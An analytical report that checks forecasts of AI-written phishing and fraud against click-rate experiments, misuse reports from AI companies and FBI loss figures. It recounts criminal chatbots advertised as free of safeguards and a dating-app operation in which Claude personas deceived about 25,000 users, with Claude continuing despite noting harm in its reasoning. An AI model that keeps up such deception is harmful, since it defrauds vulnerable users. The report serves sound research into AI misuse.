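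Hazell judged the emails by reading them and, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, never sent them, so the evidence covered only the writing. The emails were also aimed at politicians, who are unusually easy to research, as most people have no Wikipedia page. Hazell cited Darktrace's 135% rise in "novel social engineering" as a sign that such attacks were already happening, but that figure measured unusual language, not AI use.

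In a May 2024 Harvard Business Review article, republished on Schneier on Security, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath predicted that phishing would "increase drastically in quality and quantity over the coming years". They expected a vast increase in highly personal emails because full automation would cut their cost to that of a mass mailing. The article gives no figure or date for the increase.

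It also overstated what AI could do at the time. According to its summary, 60% of participants in an experiment fell for "AI-automated" phishing, which was comparable to the result for emails by human experts. But in the detailed results, only 37% fell for emails that GPT-4 wrote alone. The rate was close to 60% only for GPT-4 emails that experts had checked and edited (62%), and it was 74% for emails the experts wrote themselves.

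### Two tests on university volunteers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues describe the experiment behind those figures in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*. They recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect marketing emails and promised each a $5 gift card. They randomly divided the volunteers into four groups and sent everyone in a group the same email, which offered a Starbucks gift card.

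| Email | Click rate, all participants | Click rate, active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Designed by human experts | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 guided by experts' rules | 43% | 81% |

The 37%, 62% and 74% in the Harvard Business Review article are the midpoints of these ranges. The second column leaves out people who may never have checked their email. It probably overstates the true rates, because everyone who clicked counted as active, but it also leaves out people who read the email, ignored it and then skipped the follow-up survey.

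The study barely tested spear phishing, because the researchers chose one popular brand for everybody. People waiting for a gift card may also be unusually willing to click on an offer of one. The experts' email had a logo and the recipient's name, while GPT-4's did not name the university, so the gap between their results reflects more than the quality of the writing.

A second experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), made the emails much more personal. The researchers built a tool that searched the web for each of 101 volunteers, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Each email cost about four cents. Doing the same work by hand for four people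 took the researchers about 34 minutes per person.

The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The gap between the AI emails and the spam is too large to be due to chance, even with so few people. The tie between the AI and the human experts is much weaker evidence. The automated emails got 14 clicks from 26 people, so their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%, and the AI could have been clearly better or clearly worse than the experts.

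The experts and the AI also had different tasks. The experts wrote a single email about research work that would suit students of any subject, and everyone in their group received it. This one email, by someone who knew the audience, did as well as the AI's 26 individually researched emails. Heiding and colleagues expected the shared email to do worse with a larger and more varied audience. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

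The control email advertised a workshop that cost several hundred dollars, so its low click rate may be partly due to the offer, not just the lack of personal detail. But the survey gives some direct evidence that the detail helped. About 40% of survey respondents in the two AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

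A formatting mistake shows how fragile the results are. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the published version of the study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, reports that the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails ran on through the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The difference could easily be due to chance, but without the mistake the experts' click rate might have been well below the AI's.

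### The origin of Microsoft's 54%

Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* gives click rates of 54% for AI phishing and 12% for other phishing. Kaseya repeated these figures, and WatchGuard traced them to Microsoft. Both figures match the 101-person experiment, first released in 2024, which is very probably their source, although the match is the only evidence for the link.

If so, a comparison that companies quote as a general fact about phishing is based on 17 clicks among 52 university volunteers. The 12% is the click rate for one adapted spam email, not for human-written phishing in general. The comparison also omits the human experts' email, which had the same 54% click rate as the AI-written one. The experiment supports the claim that a well-targeted email gets more clicks than spam, but not that an AI-written email gets more than a human-written one.

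### A test on 7,700 employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a far larger experiment, which covered 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Starting from only an email address, the researchers' software searched the web, and LLMs on the researchers' own hardware wrote a profile of each person and then a phishing email.

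The search found public information about only 4,010 employees, or 52%, even though the institution publishes staff directories. The other 48% could not receive a personalised email, which is an important limit on the forecast. They instead received one of two generic emails, a password-reset message written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. Some employees with public information also received the generic emails, for comparison.

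| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's 10.0% click rate for the LLM's personalised emails is a share of emails sent, while its other rates are shares of emails delivered. Its headline result, that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, matches the figure for all the personalised emails, including those written by a person. The LLM's emails alone drew about 2.6 times as many clicks as the generic ones.

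Even that overstates the effect of personalisation, because the two kinds of email went to different people. Most recipients of generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked less often than colleagues with public information, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive. Among employees with public information, 32 of 547 clicked on a generic email, or 5.9%. The click rate for the LLM's personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high. Because there were only 32 clicks on generic emails in this group, the true ratio could be from about 1.25 to 2.5, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

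The emails' topics may explain some of the remaining gap. The personalised emails included conference invitations and offers of collaboration, while the human-written generic email closely resembled messages from the university's earlier training, which staff may have learned to recognise.

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human-personalised emails, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each person. These emails had more than twice the click rate of the LLM's, though both used similar information and the same invented senders. The group was small, but even the low end of the plausible range for the human-written emails' click rate, about 17%, is well above the LLM's rate.

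This contradicts the tie in the 101-person experiment, probably in part because the Braunschweig researchers used small models that ran on a single graphics processor. In a trial with a few volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than those models, so the result probably underestimates what an attacker could do with the best models. The comparison was also more demanding for the models because the human expert wrote to each person individually instead of sending everyone the same email.

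The LLM's emails got the fewest clicks from the people it had the most information about. The click rate was 12.7% among people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% among those with the longest. The researchers found that with more material, the model paraphrased more and the emails strayed further from the facts about the person. People with a large public presence may also be more cautious, although they were only slightly less likely than others to click on generic emails. In either case, Hazell's test on members of parliament may have involved people who are easy to research but hard to fool.

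### Hoxhunt's contest between AI and people

Hoxhunt, the training company whose figures on real phishing jumped in December 2025, has compared AI with its own human attackers three times. Hoxhunt (2023) announced in March of that year that people still wrote more effective phishing than ChatGPT, based on simulated attacks on more than 53,000 email users. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports that AI had taken the lead two years later. (A red team is a group that attacks an organisation with its permission, to test its defenses.)

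| Round | Click rate, AI | Click rate, people | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | about 10% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | about 24% higher |

Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) pointed out that the click rate for human-written emails almost halved over the two years, while the rate for AI emails never returned to its March 2023 level. AI emails overtook human-written ones because the human-written ones became much less effective.

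Hoxhunt considers the ratio between the two rates more informative than either rate alone. That is reasonable, because all the recipients were its own trainees, and the ratio allows for any general improvement in their ability to spot phishing. But it cannot separate the effect of better models from that of a better method. In 2023, ChatGPT and the human team each worked from the same single instruction. By November 2024, the company was using an AI agent that had access to each user's role and country and improved through repeated revisions.

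The agent wrote new attacks and also improved attacks that people had written. Hoxhunt does not report separate results for the two, so some of the AI's success may have come from human work.

The change between the last two rounds is the best evidence of progress. In those few months the human rate barely moved, while the AI rate rose by about a third. Each round included 70,000 AI-written emails. Hoxhunt's headline figure, a 55% improvement relative to people since 2023, is harder to interpret. It adds AI's initial 31% deficit to its later 24% lead, but the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate rose by about 80%, from 0.69 to 1.24.

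Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the result because it now sells the agent as part of its training. Osterman Research suggested repeating the contest on employees who had taken conventional training instead of Hoxhunt's, which would show whether the result applies more widely.

### Why the click rates differ so much

AI-written targeted emails had a click rate of 54% in one experiment, about 10% in another and under 3% in a third, probably in large part because the recipients differed. The 101 volunteers in the first had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers what they studied or worked on. The Braunschweig employees in the second were warned a week before the emails began and told to delete anything suspicious. Hoxhunt's users, in the third, get simulated phishing as part of their training. Click rates may also depend on the workplace. The Braunschweig paper cites an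 experiment by Weinz and colleagues in which click rates for LLM-written phishing exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

The researchers also took steps to get their emails delivered. In the 101-person experiment they reworded the control email until every email program they tried accepted it, and at Braunschweig they had the university's spam filter let everything through. The published rates are therefore mostly for people who received the email. If a filter stopped nine in ten of the LLM's personalised emails, the Braunschweig result would fall from about 10% of emails delivered to about 1% of emails sent.

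Ordinary filters might not stop many of these emails. When the Braunschweig researchers sent 3,949 of theirs through the university's filter, it flagged one. They noted that the filter could have caught many more by looking for the invented senders' names, which the researchers had reused. Heiding and colleagues found that LLMs can catch such emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated all 51 AI-written emails from their experiment as suspicious, including the 14 that had fooled people without any human corrections, while GPT-4o caught only 15%.

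Claude also flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but 18 is too few to show that it would be safe as a filter. A filter that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

The results depend as much on the baseline as on the recipients. The table shows the click rate for AI-written emails divided by the rate for each alternative. The GPT-4 email in the first row was barely personalised.

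| Experiment | Compared with generic emails | Compared with experts' emails |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 112 people | 1.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Braunschweig, people with public information | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Not tested | 1.2 |

AI-generated phishing emails were more effective than generic ones in every study that compared the two. Compared with emails written by experts, they ranged from less than half as effective to slightly more effective. The comparison with generic emails matters more for the forecast, because most people were never worth an expert's time. For people whom criminals would have researched by hand anyway, the comparison with experts is the relevant one.

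The generic ratios also give values for *r*, the response to an AI-written message relative to a human-written one. If criminals replaced half of their generic phishing with AI-personalised emails, and clicks led to losses as often as before, total losses would rise by 40% with the Braunschweig ratio of 1.8 and nearly triple with the ratio of 4.7 from the 101-person experiment. The larger experiment is the better guide, although stronger models could raise the ratio.

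### Whether spear phishing became as cheap as spam

The forecast was right that researching people and writing them personalised emails would become much cheaper. The Braunschweig emails cost about $120 for 4,010 people, or three cents each. Each email took 45 seconds of computing time, compared with seven minutes for a person. Seven minutes of work costs about $4 at the average US wage Heiding and colleagues use, and about 26 cents at their global average of $2.25 an hour, which is still nearly nine times the cost of using the LLM.

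Personalised phishing remained slightly more expensive than bulk phishing. In their first paper, Heiding and colleagues assumed that scaling up fully automated spear phishing would cost a negligible amount, so that reaching a million people would cost hardly more than reaching 112. At the three cents per email measured later, a million emails would cost $30,000 to research and write. A generic email costs almost nothing per recipient because the sender writes it only once. Personalisation is worth the added cost only if the extra clicks bring in enough money to cover it.

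The experiments can't show how often criminals send such emails, because researchers sent all the emails in them. In November 2024 Hoxhunt's AI was already almost as effective as its human attackers, but the company estimated that AI had written only 0.7% to 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters that year. This low share suggests that criminals were slow to use what the experiments had shown to be possible, though filters may have stopped a larger share of AI-written emails than of others. In April 2025 Hoxhunt predicted that sellers of phishing kits would "soon" adopt AI spear phishing on a mass scale, but again gave no date.

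## What criminals have been seen doing with AI

The best evidence of what criminals do with LLMs comes from AI companies, which can read what banned users typed. Their records show that criminals mostly use LLMs to do familiar work faster, such as translating messages and writing code. In 2026, AI companies and security companies described a few operations that had automated far more, including one that used thousands of invented personas to chat with dating-app users. These cases do not show how common such operations are.

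### Chatbots sold to criminals

In July 2023 SlashNext, which later announced the 1,265% rise in phishing, described a chatbot called WormGPT. Its seller advertised it on a hacking forum as free of ChatGPT's restrictions. A tester had it write a BEC email and found the result unsettlingly persuasive. The same month another security company, Netenrich, described FraudGPT, which was offered for $200 a month. Advertisements alone don't show that anyone used these tools. WormGPT's maker shut it down in August, after it attracted press attention.

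Criminals were not very impressed by AI. In November 2023 the security company Sophos reported on four criminal forums. On two of them it found only about 100 posts about AI, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the posts were sceptical, and some accused the sellers of criminal chatbots of swindling their customers. When Sophos looked again in early 2025, attitudes had changed little, although a few people had added AI to their tools for sending spam.

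Forum posts are an indirect measure of how criminals use AI, because a scammer who translates messages with ordinary ChatGPT has little reason to post about it. OpenAI has records of networks of such scammers.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, from researching a target to stealing its data. The most common use was writing malware, found in 560 of the accounts (67%).

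Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* used an earlier version of the data, covering 793 users, as the blogger jcmunera notes in *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access, the stage at which an attacker first gets into a victim's systems. This figure doesn't show how many of the users did phishing or how much of their overall activity was phishing. If initial access made up a tenth of all the activity, for example, phishing would make up 4.4%.

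The median user in Verizon's data sought help from AI with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. Verizon's web page presents the 15 as the number of attack techniques that generative AI now supports, and TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* also reports that attackers used AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques". Both descriptions make the range of uses look much too narrow. Over the full year, Guru and colleagues found a median of 16 techniques per account but 482 different techniques across all accounts.

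Fewer than 2.5% of the observations in Verizon's data involved less common techniques, for which few examples of malware already existed. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main effect so far was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". Verizon warned that this judgement might soon be obsolete. The 2.5% figure measures how novel the techniques were, so it would not rise if a gang used AI to send ten times as much ordinary phishing.

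Banned accounts are a biased sample of the criminals who use AI. Anthropic can only ban the accounts it notices, and a request for malware is much easier to notice than a request to translate a letter from a bank. Suppose 1,000 phishers use a chatbot for translation and 100 hackers use it to write malware. If the company catches 2% of the phishers and half of the hackers, it bans 20 phishers and 50 hackers. Phishers are then 91% of the criminal users but only 29% of the banned ones.

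Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts that had too little detail to identify the techniques. Busy users leave more detail, so the median of 16 is probably too high for criminal users in general. Four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that programmers are much more common in the sample than in the average scam centre. The sample excludes criminals who use only other companies' models or run open ones on their own computers. It also excludes criminals who use no AI, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of phishing is made with AI.

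Even the trend within the sample is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues report an 8.6% decrease in phishing between the first and second halves of the year, and an 8.9% increase in searches for user accounts, which attackers usually run after breaking in. Criminals may have been moving from writing emails to the later stages of an attack. But Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to a related change, the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of users it rated as medium risk or higher.

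### OpenAI's scam networks

OpenAI's records include more of the fraud that ordinary people encounter. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that the company had banned over three months. Most added AI to scams they were already running, and most requests were for fairly simple tasks like translation. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its workers asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online fraud.

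AI translation can help scammers a lot. One Cambodian network sent text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people into WhatsApp groups where about half a dozen accounts were discussing an investment. The scammers controlled all of those accounts and used an LLM to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Planting fake investors is an old trick, but without an LLM the network would have needed good English writers or clumsier translation software.

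OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a phishing case from the same period. Chinese-speaking users, whose activity fitted the needs of China's intelligence services, used ChatGPT to draft formal, polite emails in several languages. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. They often asked for small changes in tone or local wording, but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

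The same users looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to find targets on web pages and write something likely to interest each one. Brundage and colleagues expected this kind of mass personalisation in 2018, but OpenAI could not confirm that the users went ahead with it. OpenAI found no new tactics in the hacking cases it described that autumn.

By February 2026 OpenAI had found a scam that partly automated its conversations with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where they received a mixture of automated replies and messages from people using ChatGPT. A "mentor" then pressed them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive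 tasks.

OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, and it could not verify their claims. It also concluded that targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. Across the scams and propaganda campaigns in the report, AI-written content alone did not seem to determine how much attention an operation got.

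The next large case was similar. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts from Poipet, a Cambodian border town, after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers had used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages and write internal notices, according to IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026). The total losses were unknown, though some scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that the network ran fake-police scams as well as romance and investment fraud.

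OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than criminals use it to run them. In its recap of a public event, OpenAI dropped "up to" and gave the ratio as three.

The ratio still implies a great deal of misuse. OpenAI also reported that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If that means at least two million checks, and scam use is at least a third as common, criminals use ChatGPT for scams about 670,000 times a month or more. This assumes that OpenAI counted both uses in the same way, but it did not explain how it counted them. A scammer can also send one translated message to thousands of people, while a check usually protects one person.

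### Thousands of conversations at once

Schneier and Raghavan's main forecast in 2023 was that LLMs would let one scammer hold hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation of that size. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 36 a day per persona.

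The studio still needed real people, and mixed about one into the apps for every three AI personas. It paid them to handle the live video calls and social media follows that persuaded users the service was genuine. Another company's AI model suggested replies for these workers to send.

As in Schneier and Raghavan's forecast, the deception depended on long, personal conversations. The scam differed somewhat from the one they had in mind because users paid to keep matching and sending messages, whereas the victim of a typical romance scam eventually sends money to the supposed partner. Anthropic did not estimate how much users paid.

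Claude's safeguards did little to stop it. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but continued anyway.

Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, not typical ones. In an earlier and much smaller case, from 2025, somebody ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. These two cases show that criminals have automated romantic deception, but we can't tell from them how much of it is automated.

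The same report describes an espionage group that used AI to automate most of its phishing. The group's methods matched those of Russian state hackers. The AI researched and registered web addresses, configured the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them, while the human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions. Anthropic identified only a little over 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Attacks on so few targets can seriously harm the victims without visibly changing the number of phishing attacks worldwide.

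### EvilTokens and device-code phishing

The Russian-speaking group relied mainly on device-code phishing, which tricks victims into approving the attacker's login. Other criminals can rent the same technique as a service. The 1,380% increase in such attacks that Axios reported comes from Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, which describes one of the services behind the increase. That service, EvilTokens, appeared in early 2026 and targets Microsoft 365, the office software that many companies use for email.

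According to Flare's *What is EvilTokens?*, EvilTokens costs $1,500 for access plus $500 a month. At the three cents per email measured at Braunschweig, $500 would buy almost 17,000 personalised emails, so the writing can only be a small part of what customers pay for.

The service uses AI mainly to write a different lure for each victim and, after an attacker takes over an account, to search the mailbox for conversations about bank transfers. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* describes the stage after the takeover as a system for preparing business email compromise (BEC).

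The mailbox search is more interesting because most forecasts were about writing. A thief with access to hundreds of mailboxes once had to read them, or have someone else do it, to find an invoice worth diverting. If software does the reading, more break-ins can lead to a payment.

The 1,380% figure is hard to compare with other figures because it sets a four-month period against a six-month one. If Huntress compared the totals, the monthly rate rose even more, about 22-fold. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026) gives a 37-fold increase by early April, but that figure may come from a different count.

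The attacks were still a small part of all phishing. In its review of the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft described device-code phishing as an emerging technique that had not reached the scale of the main trends. By April, researchers had documented just over 1,000 phishing pages linked to EvilTokens. Even if each page counted as a separate attack, they would equal about 0.1% of the 971,181 attacks APWG recorded in the first quarter. But a small number of pages can do considerable damage. One 16-day wave affected 344 organisations in five countries.

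### How much of the rise AI explains

AI probably explains only part of the increase. Device-code phishing is about six years old, according to Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing*, and by early 2026 criminals had been able to write lures with ChatGPT for more than three years. The technique's main strength also doesn't depend on how the lure is written, because victims log in on a genuine Microsoft page and complete the second security check themselves, so there is no fake login page to spot.

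More recently, criminals have been able to rent the whole attack. ThaiCERT reported at least 11 kits that let people with little skill run convincing campaigns. Competition between sellers seems to have spread the technique further. In March 2026, Europol and Microsoft took down much of the infrastructure of Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit from 2023. It was back within weeks with device-code phishing added, according to KnowBe4's *Device Code Phishing is Surging*.

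There is some evidence that AI helped. Cisco Talos reports that Microsoft saw personalised lures written by AI and significantly higher success rates than in earlier device-code attacks. But the newer services also automated many technical steps, so the lures may not have raised the success rate. Huntress' chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, told Axios that attackers no longer need to be systems engineers because so much is automated. Ordinary software can provide much of that benefit without an LLM.

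Huntress' other evidence for AI is that no two lures in the 344-organisation wave were identical. An LLM would explain this, but so would a simple program that changes small details, as with polymorphic phishing. The more the lures differed, the stronger the evidence for AI.

Phishing techniques can also surge and decline for reasons unrelated to AI. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports 18.7 million QR code phishing attacks in March 2026, the most in at least a year. The number fell to 8.3 million in June, even though criminals had at least as much access to LLMs as before.

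The 1,380% figure combines device-code phishing kits with and without AI features, so it cannot show whether AI caused the growth. A better test would compare how fast the two kinds spread. If they spread equally fast, the likely causes would be the technique and the rental market.

Most email fraud in the same months showed little sign of careful personalisation. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million BEC attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and found that low-effort, generic opening messages made up much of the total. An LLM may have written many of them, but the senders were not using it to research each victim.

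### Documented cases and missing rates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. It concluded that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how often this happens and how much harm it does.

Anthropic's account data and most of the reporting on EvilTokens came later and give much more detail about how criminals use AI, but hardly any about how often they use it. To measure that, investigators would need to take a random sample of frauds, whether or not anybody suspected AI, and find out how the criminals carried out each one. AI companies cannot do this from their own records, which show the criminal's requests but rarely the victim. Police usually receive the victim's complaint but don't see those requests.

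## The forecast of $40 billion in AI fraud, checked against reported losses

In May 2024, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The $12.3 billion covers almost all the internet crime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2023, whether or not AI was involved. Losses have since risen fast enough that they could still reach $40 billion by 2027, but they grew faster before ChatGPT was released. Only about 4% of the 2025 losses came from complaints that mentioned AI, though nobody has measured how much fraud involves it.

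### How Deloitte reached $40 billion

Deloitte's staff gave each of the 26 crime types in the FBI's statistics a score for how much generative AI could help criminals commit it. They then assumed a growth rate for each type up to 2027 under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of AI adoption by criminals. They based their assumptions on past trends and the judgement of Deloitte's fraud specialists. The article gives neither the scores nor the growth rates, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

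Readers can check the starting point of Deloitte's forecast against FBI data. The 2023 losses that the FBI lists for its 26 crime types add up to $12.35 billion, slightly below its published total of $12.5 billion. The sum includes losses from ransomware, harassment and threats of violence as well as fraud. Deloitte did not estimate how much of it involved AI. It therefore forecast that losses from all reported internet crime could more than triple, with AI driving the growth.

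The $40 billion figure was also the top of a range. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* put the conservative scenario at about $22 billion, and The Daily Hodl (2024) put the base scenario at $30 billion. The table shows the steady growth each scenario would require and the 2025 losses it implies.

| Scenario | Losses in 2027 | Growth per year | Losses in 2025 on this path |
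|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $22 billion | 16% | $16.5 billion |
| Base | $30 billion | 25% | $19.2 billion |
| Aggressive | $40 billion | 34% | $22.2 billion |

Victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, which is between the forecast's base and aggressive paths. If losses keep growing at that year's rate of 26%, they will reach about $33 billion in 2027. To reach $40 billion, they would have to grow by 38% in both 2026 and 2027.

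Many retellings changed what the forecast was about. The Daily Hodl described the whole amount as "fraud from generative AI". Quartz called it US banking losses, but the FBI counts what victims lose, and more than half of the 2025 total involved cryptocurrency. DuckDuckGoose, which sells tools for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of people, made with AI), attributed the $12.3 billion to "deepfake-enabled financial crime" in *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*. If that were right, deepfakes would have caused nearly all the losses from internet crime reported in the US in 2023.

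Deloitte later published a narrower forecast, covering only scams in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. Using FTC data instead of the FBI's, Deloitte expected losses to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion by 2028, or to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaced defenses. That is growth of 16% or 22% a year, compared with the 34% needed to reach $40 billion in the earlier forecast. Deloitte expected AI to drive growth in both scenarios, so the $3.3 billion gap between them reflects only part of AI's expected effect.

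### Growth before and after ChatGPT

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | $2.7 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | $3.4 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | $4.1 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | $4.3 billion |

Losses grew by a smaller percentage in each of the three years after ChatGPT's release than in either of the two years before it, although the dollar increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest in the table. Percentages are the fairer comparison if fraud tends to grow in proportion to its size, as it would if gangs spent their profits on expansion. But 2021 and 2022 may have been unusual, because the pandemic moved so much of life online.

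Reported losses were roughly $1 billion in 2015 and grew by about a third a year until 2020, compared with 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. If they had kept growing at the 2015–2020 rate after 2023, they would reach between $37 billion and $40 billion in 2027. A forecaster could therefore have come close to Deloitte's highest scenario by extending the old trend, without considering AI. If losses reach $40 billion, that will be weak evidence that AI was the cause.

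The slower growth doesn't show that AI had no effect either, because losses might have grown even more slowly without AI. Complaints to the FBI rose by only 1% between 2020 and 2022, from 791,790 to 800,944, but by 26% over the next three years, to just over a million. That fits the idea that AI helps criminals reach more people, but most of the recent growth in losses came from a higher average loss per complaint, which rose from about $12,900 in 2022 to $20,700 in 2025.

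### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise (BEC), the crime Deloitte used to illustrate how AI could help fraudsters, accounted for $30 million.

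These numbers are probably far too low to reflect how often fraudsters use AI, because many victims do not recognise it. Only 135 of the 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, or about 0.5%, mentioned AI. Yet the Columbia–Barracuda study estimated that AI wrote at least 14% of the BEC emails it examined by April 2025. If such emails succeed as often as others, about 3,500 of the complaints would have involved one, roughly 26 times the number the FBI labelled as involving AI. The two sources cover different victims and the 14% is uncertain, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

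The label can also overstate AI use, especially in investment fraud, where scammers may mention AI only in the sales pitch. Even a perfect count would not measure the losses AI caused, because many victims would have lost the same money to a scammer who wrote every message by hand. Even if there were no AI-related losses in 2024 and nobody would have lost the $893 million without AI, the labelled complaints would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in 2025. To explain all of it, the losses caused by AI would have to be almost five times the labelled amount. Nobody has shown that they were, though it is possible, since many victims may not recognise AI.

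### Which kinds of fraud grew

If AI were driving losses mainly by improving fraudulent writing, we would expect large increases in the crimes that depend most on such writing. The FBI's figures only partly match this.

| Crime type | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | AI-related share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4,570 million | $8,649 million | +89% | 7.3% |
| BEC | $2,947 million | $3,047 million | +3% | 1.0% |
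| Tech support | $925 million | $2,135 million | +131% | 0.9% |
| Romance | $653 million | $929 million | +42% | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | +102% | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $19 million | $216 million | 11.5-fold | 4.8% |

BEC losses are the clearest case so far of the forecast falling short. BEC depends on convincing emails, which LLMs had made easy to write by 2023. Deloitte estimated that email fraud using generative AI could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario, up from $2.7 billion for all BEC in 2022. If losses had grown toward that figure at a steady rate, they would have reached about $6.4 billion in 2025, more than twice what victims reported. Reported losses would now have to almost double in both 2026 and 2027 to reach it. Criminals may well be sending more and better BEC emails, but if so, something that happens after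 the emails are sent is preventing most of the extra losses.

Investment fraud is much better evidence for an effect of AI. It accounted for almost half of the growth in total losses between 2023 and 2025. Complaints rose by 84%, while the average loss barely changed, from $115,000 to $119,000, so criminals were finding more victims. The FBI reports that investment scammers often use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly, which would help them do this. But hiring more people to chat with victims would have the same effect, and tech support fraud grew even faster although hardly any complaints about it mentioned AI.

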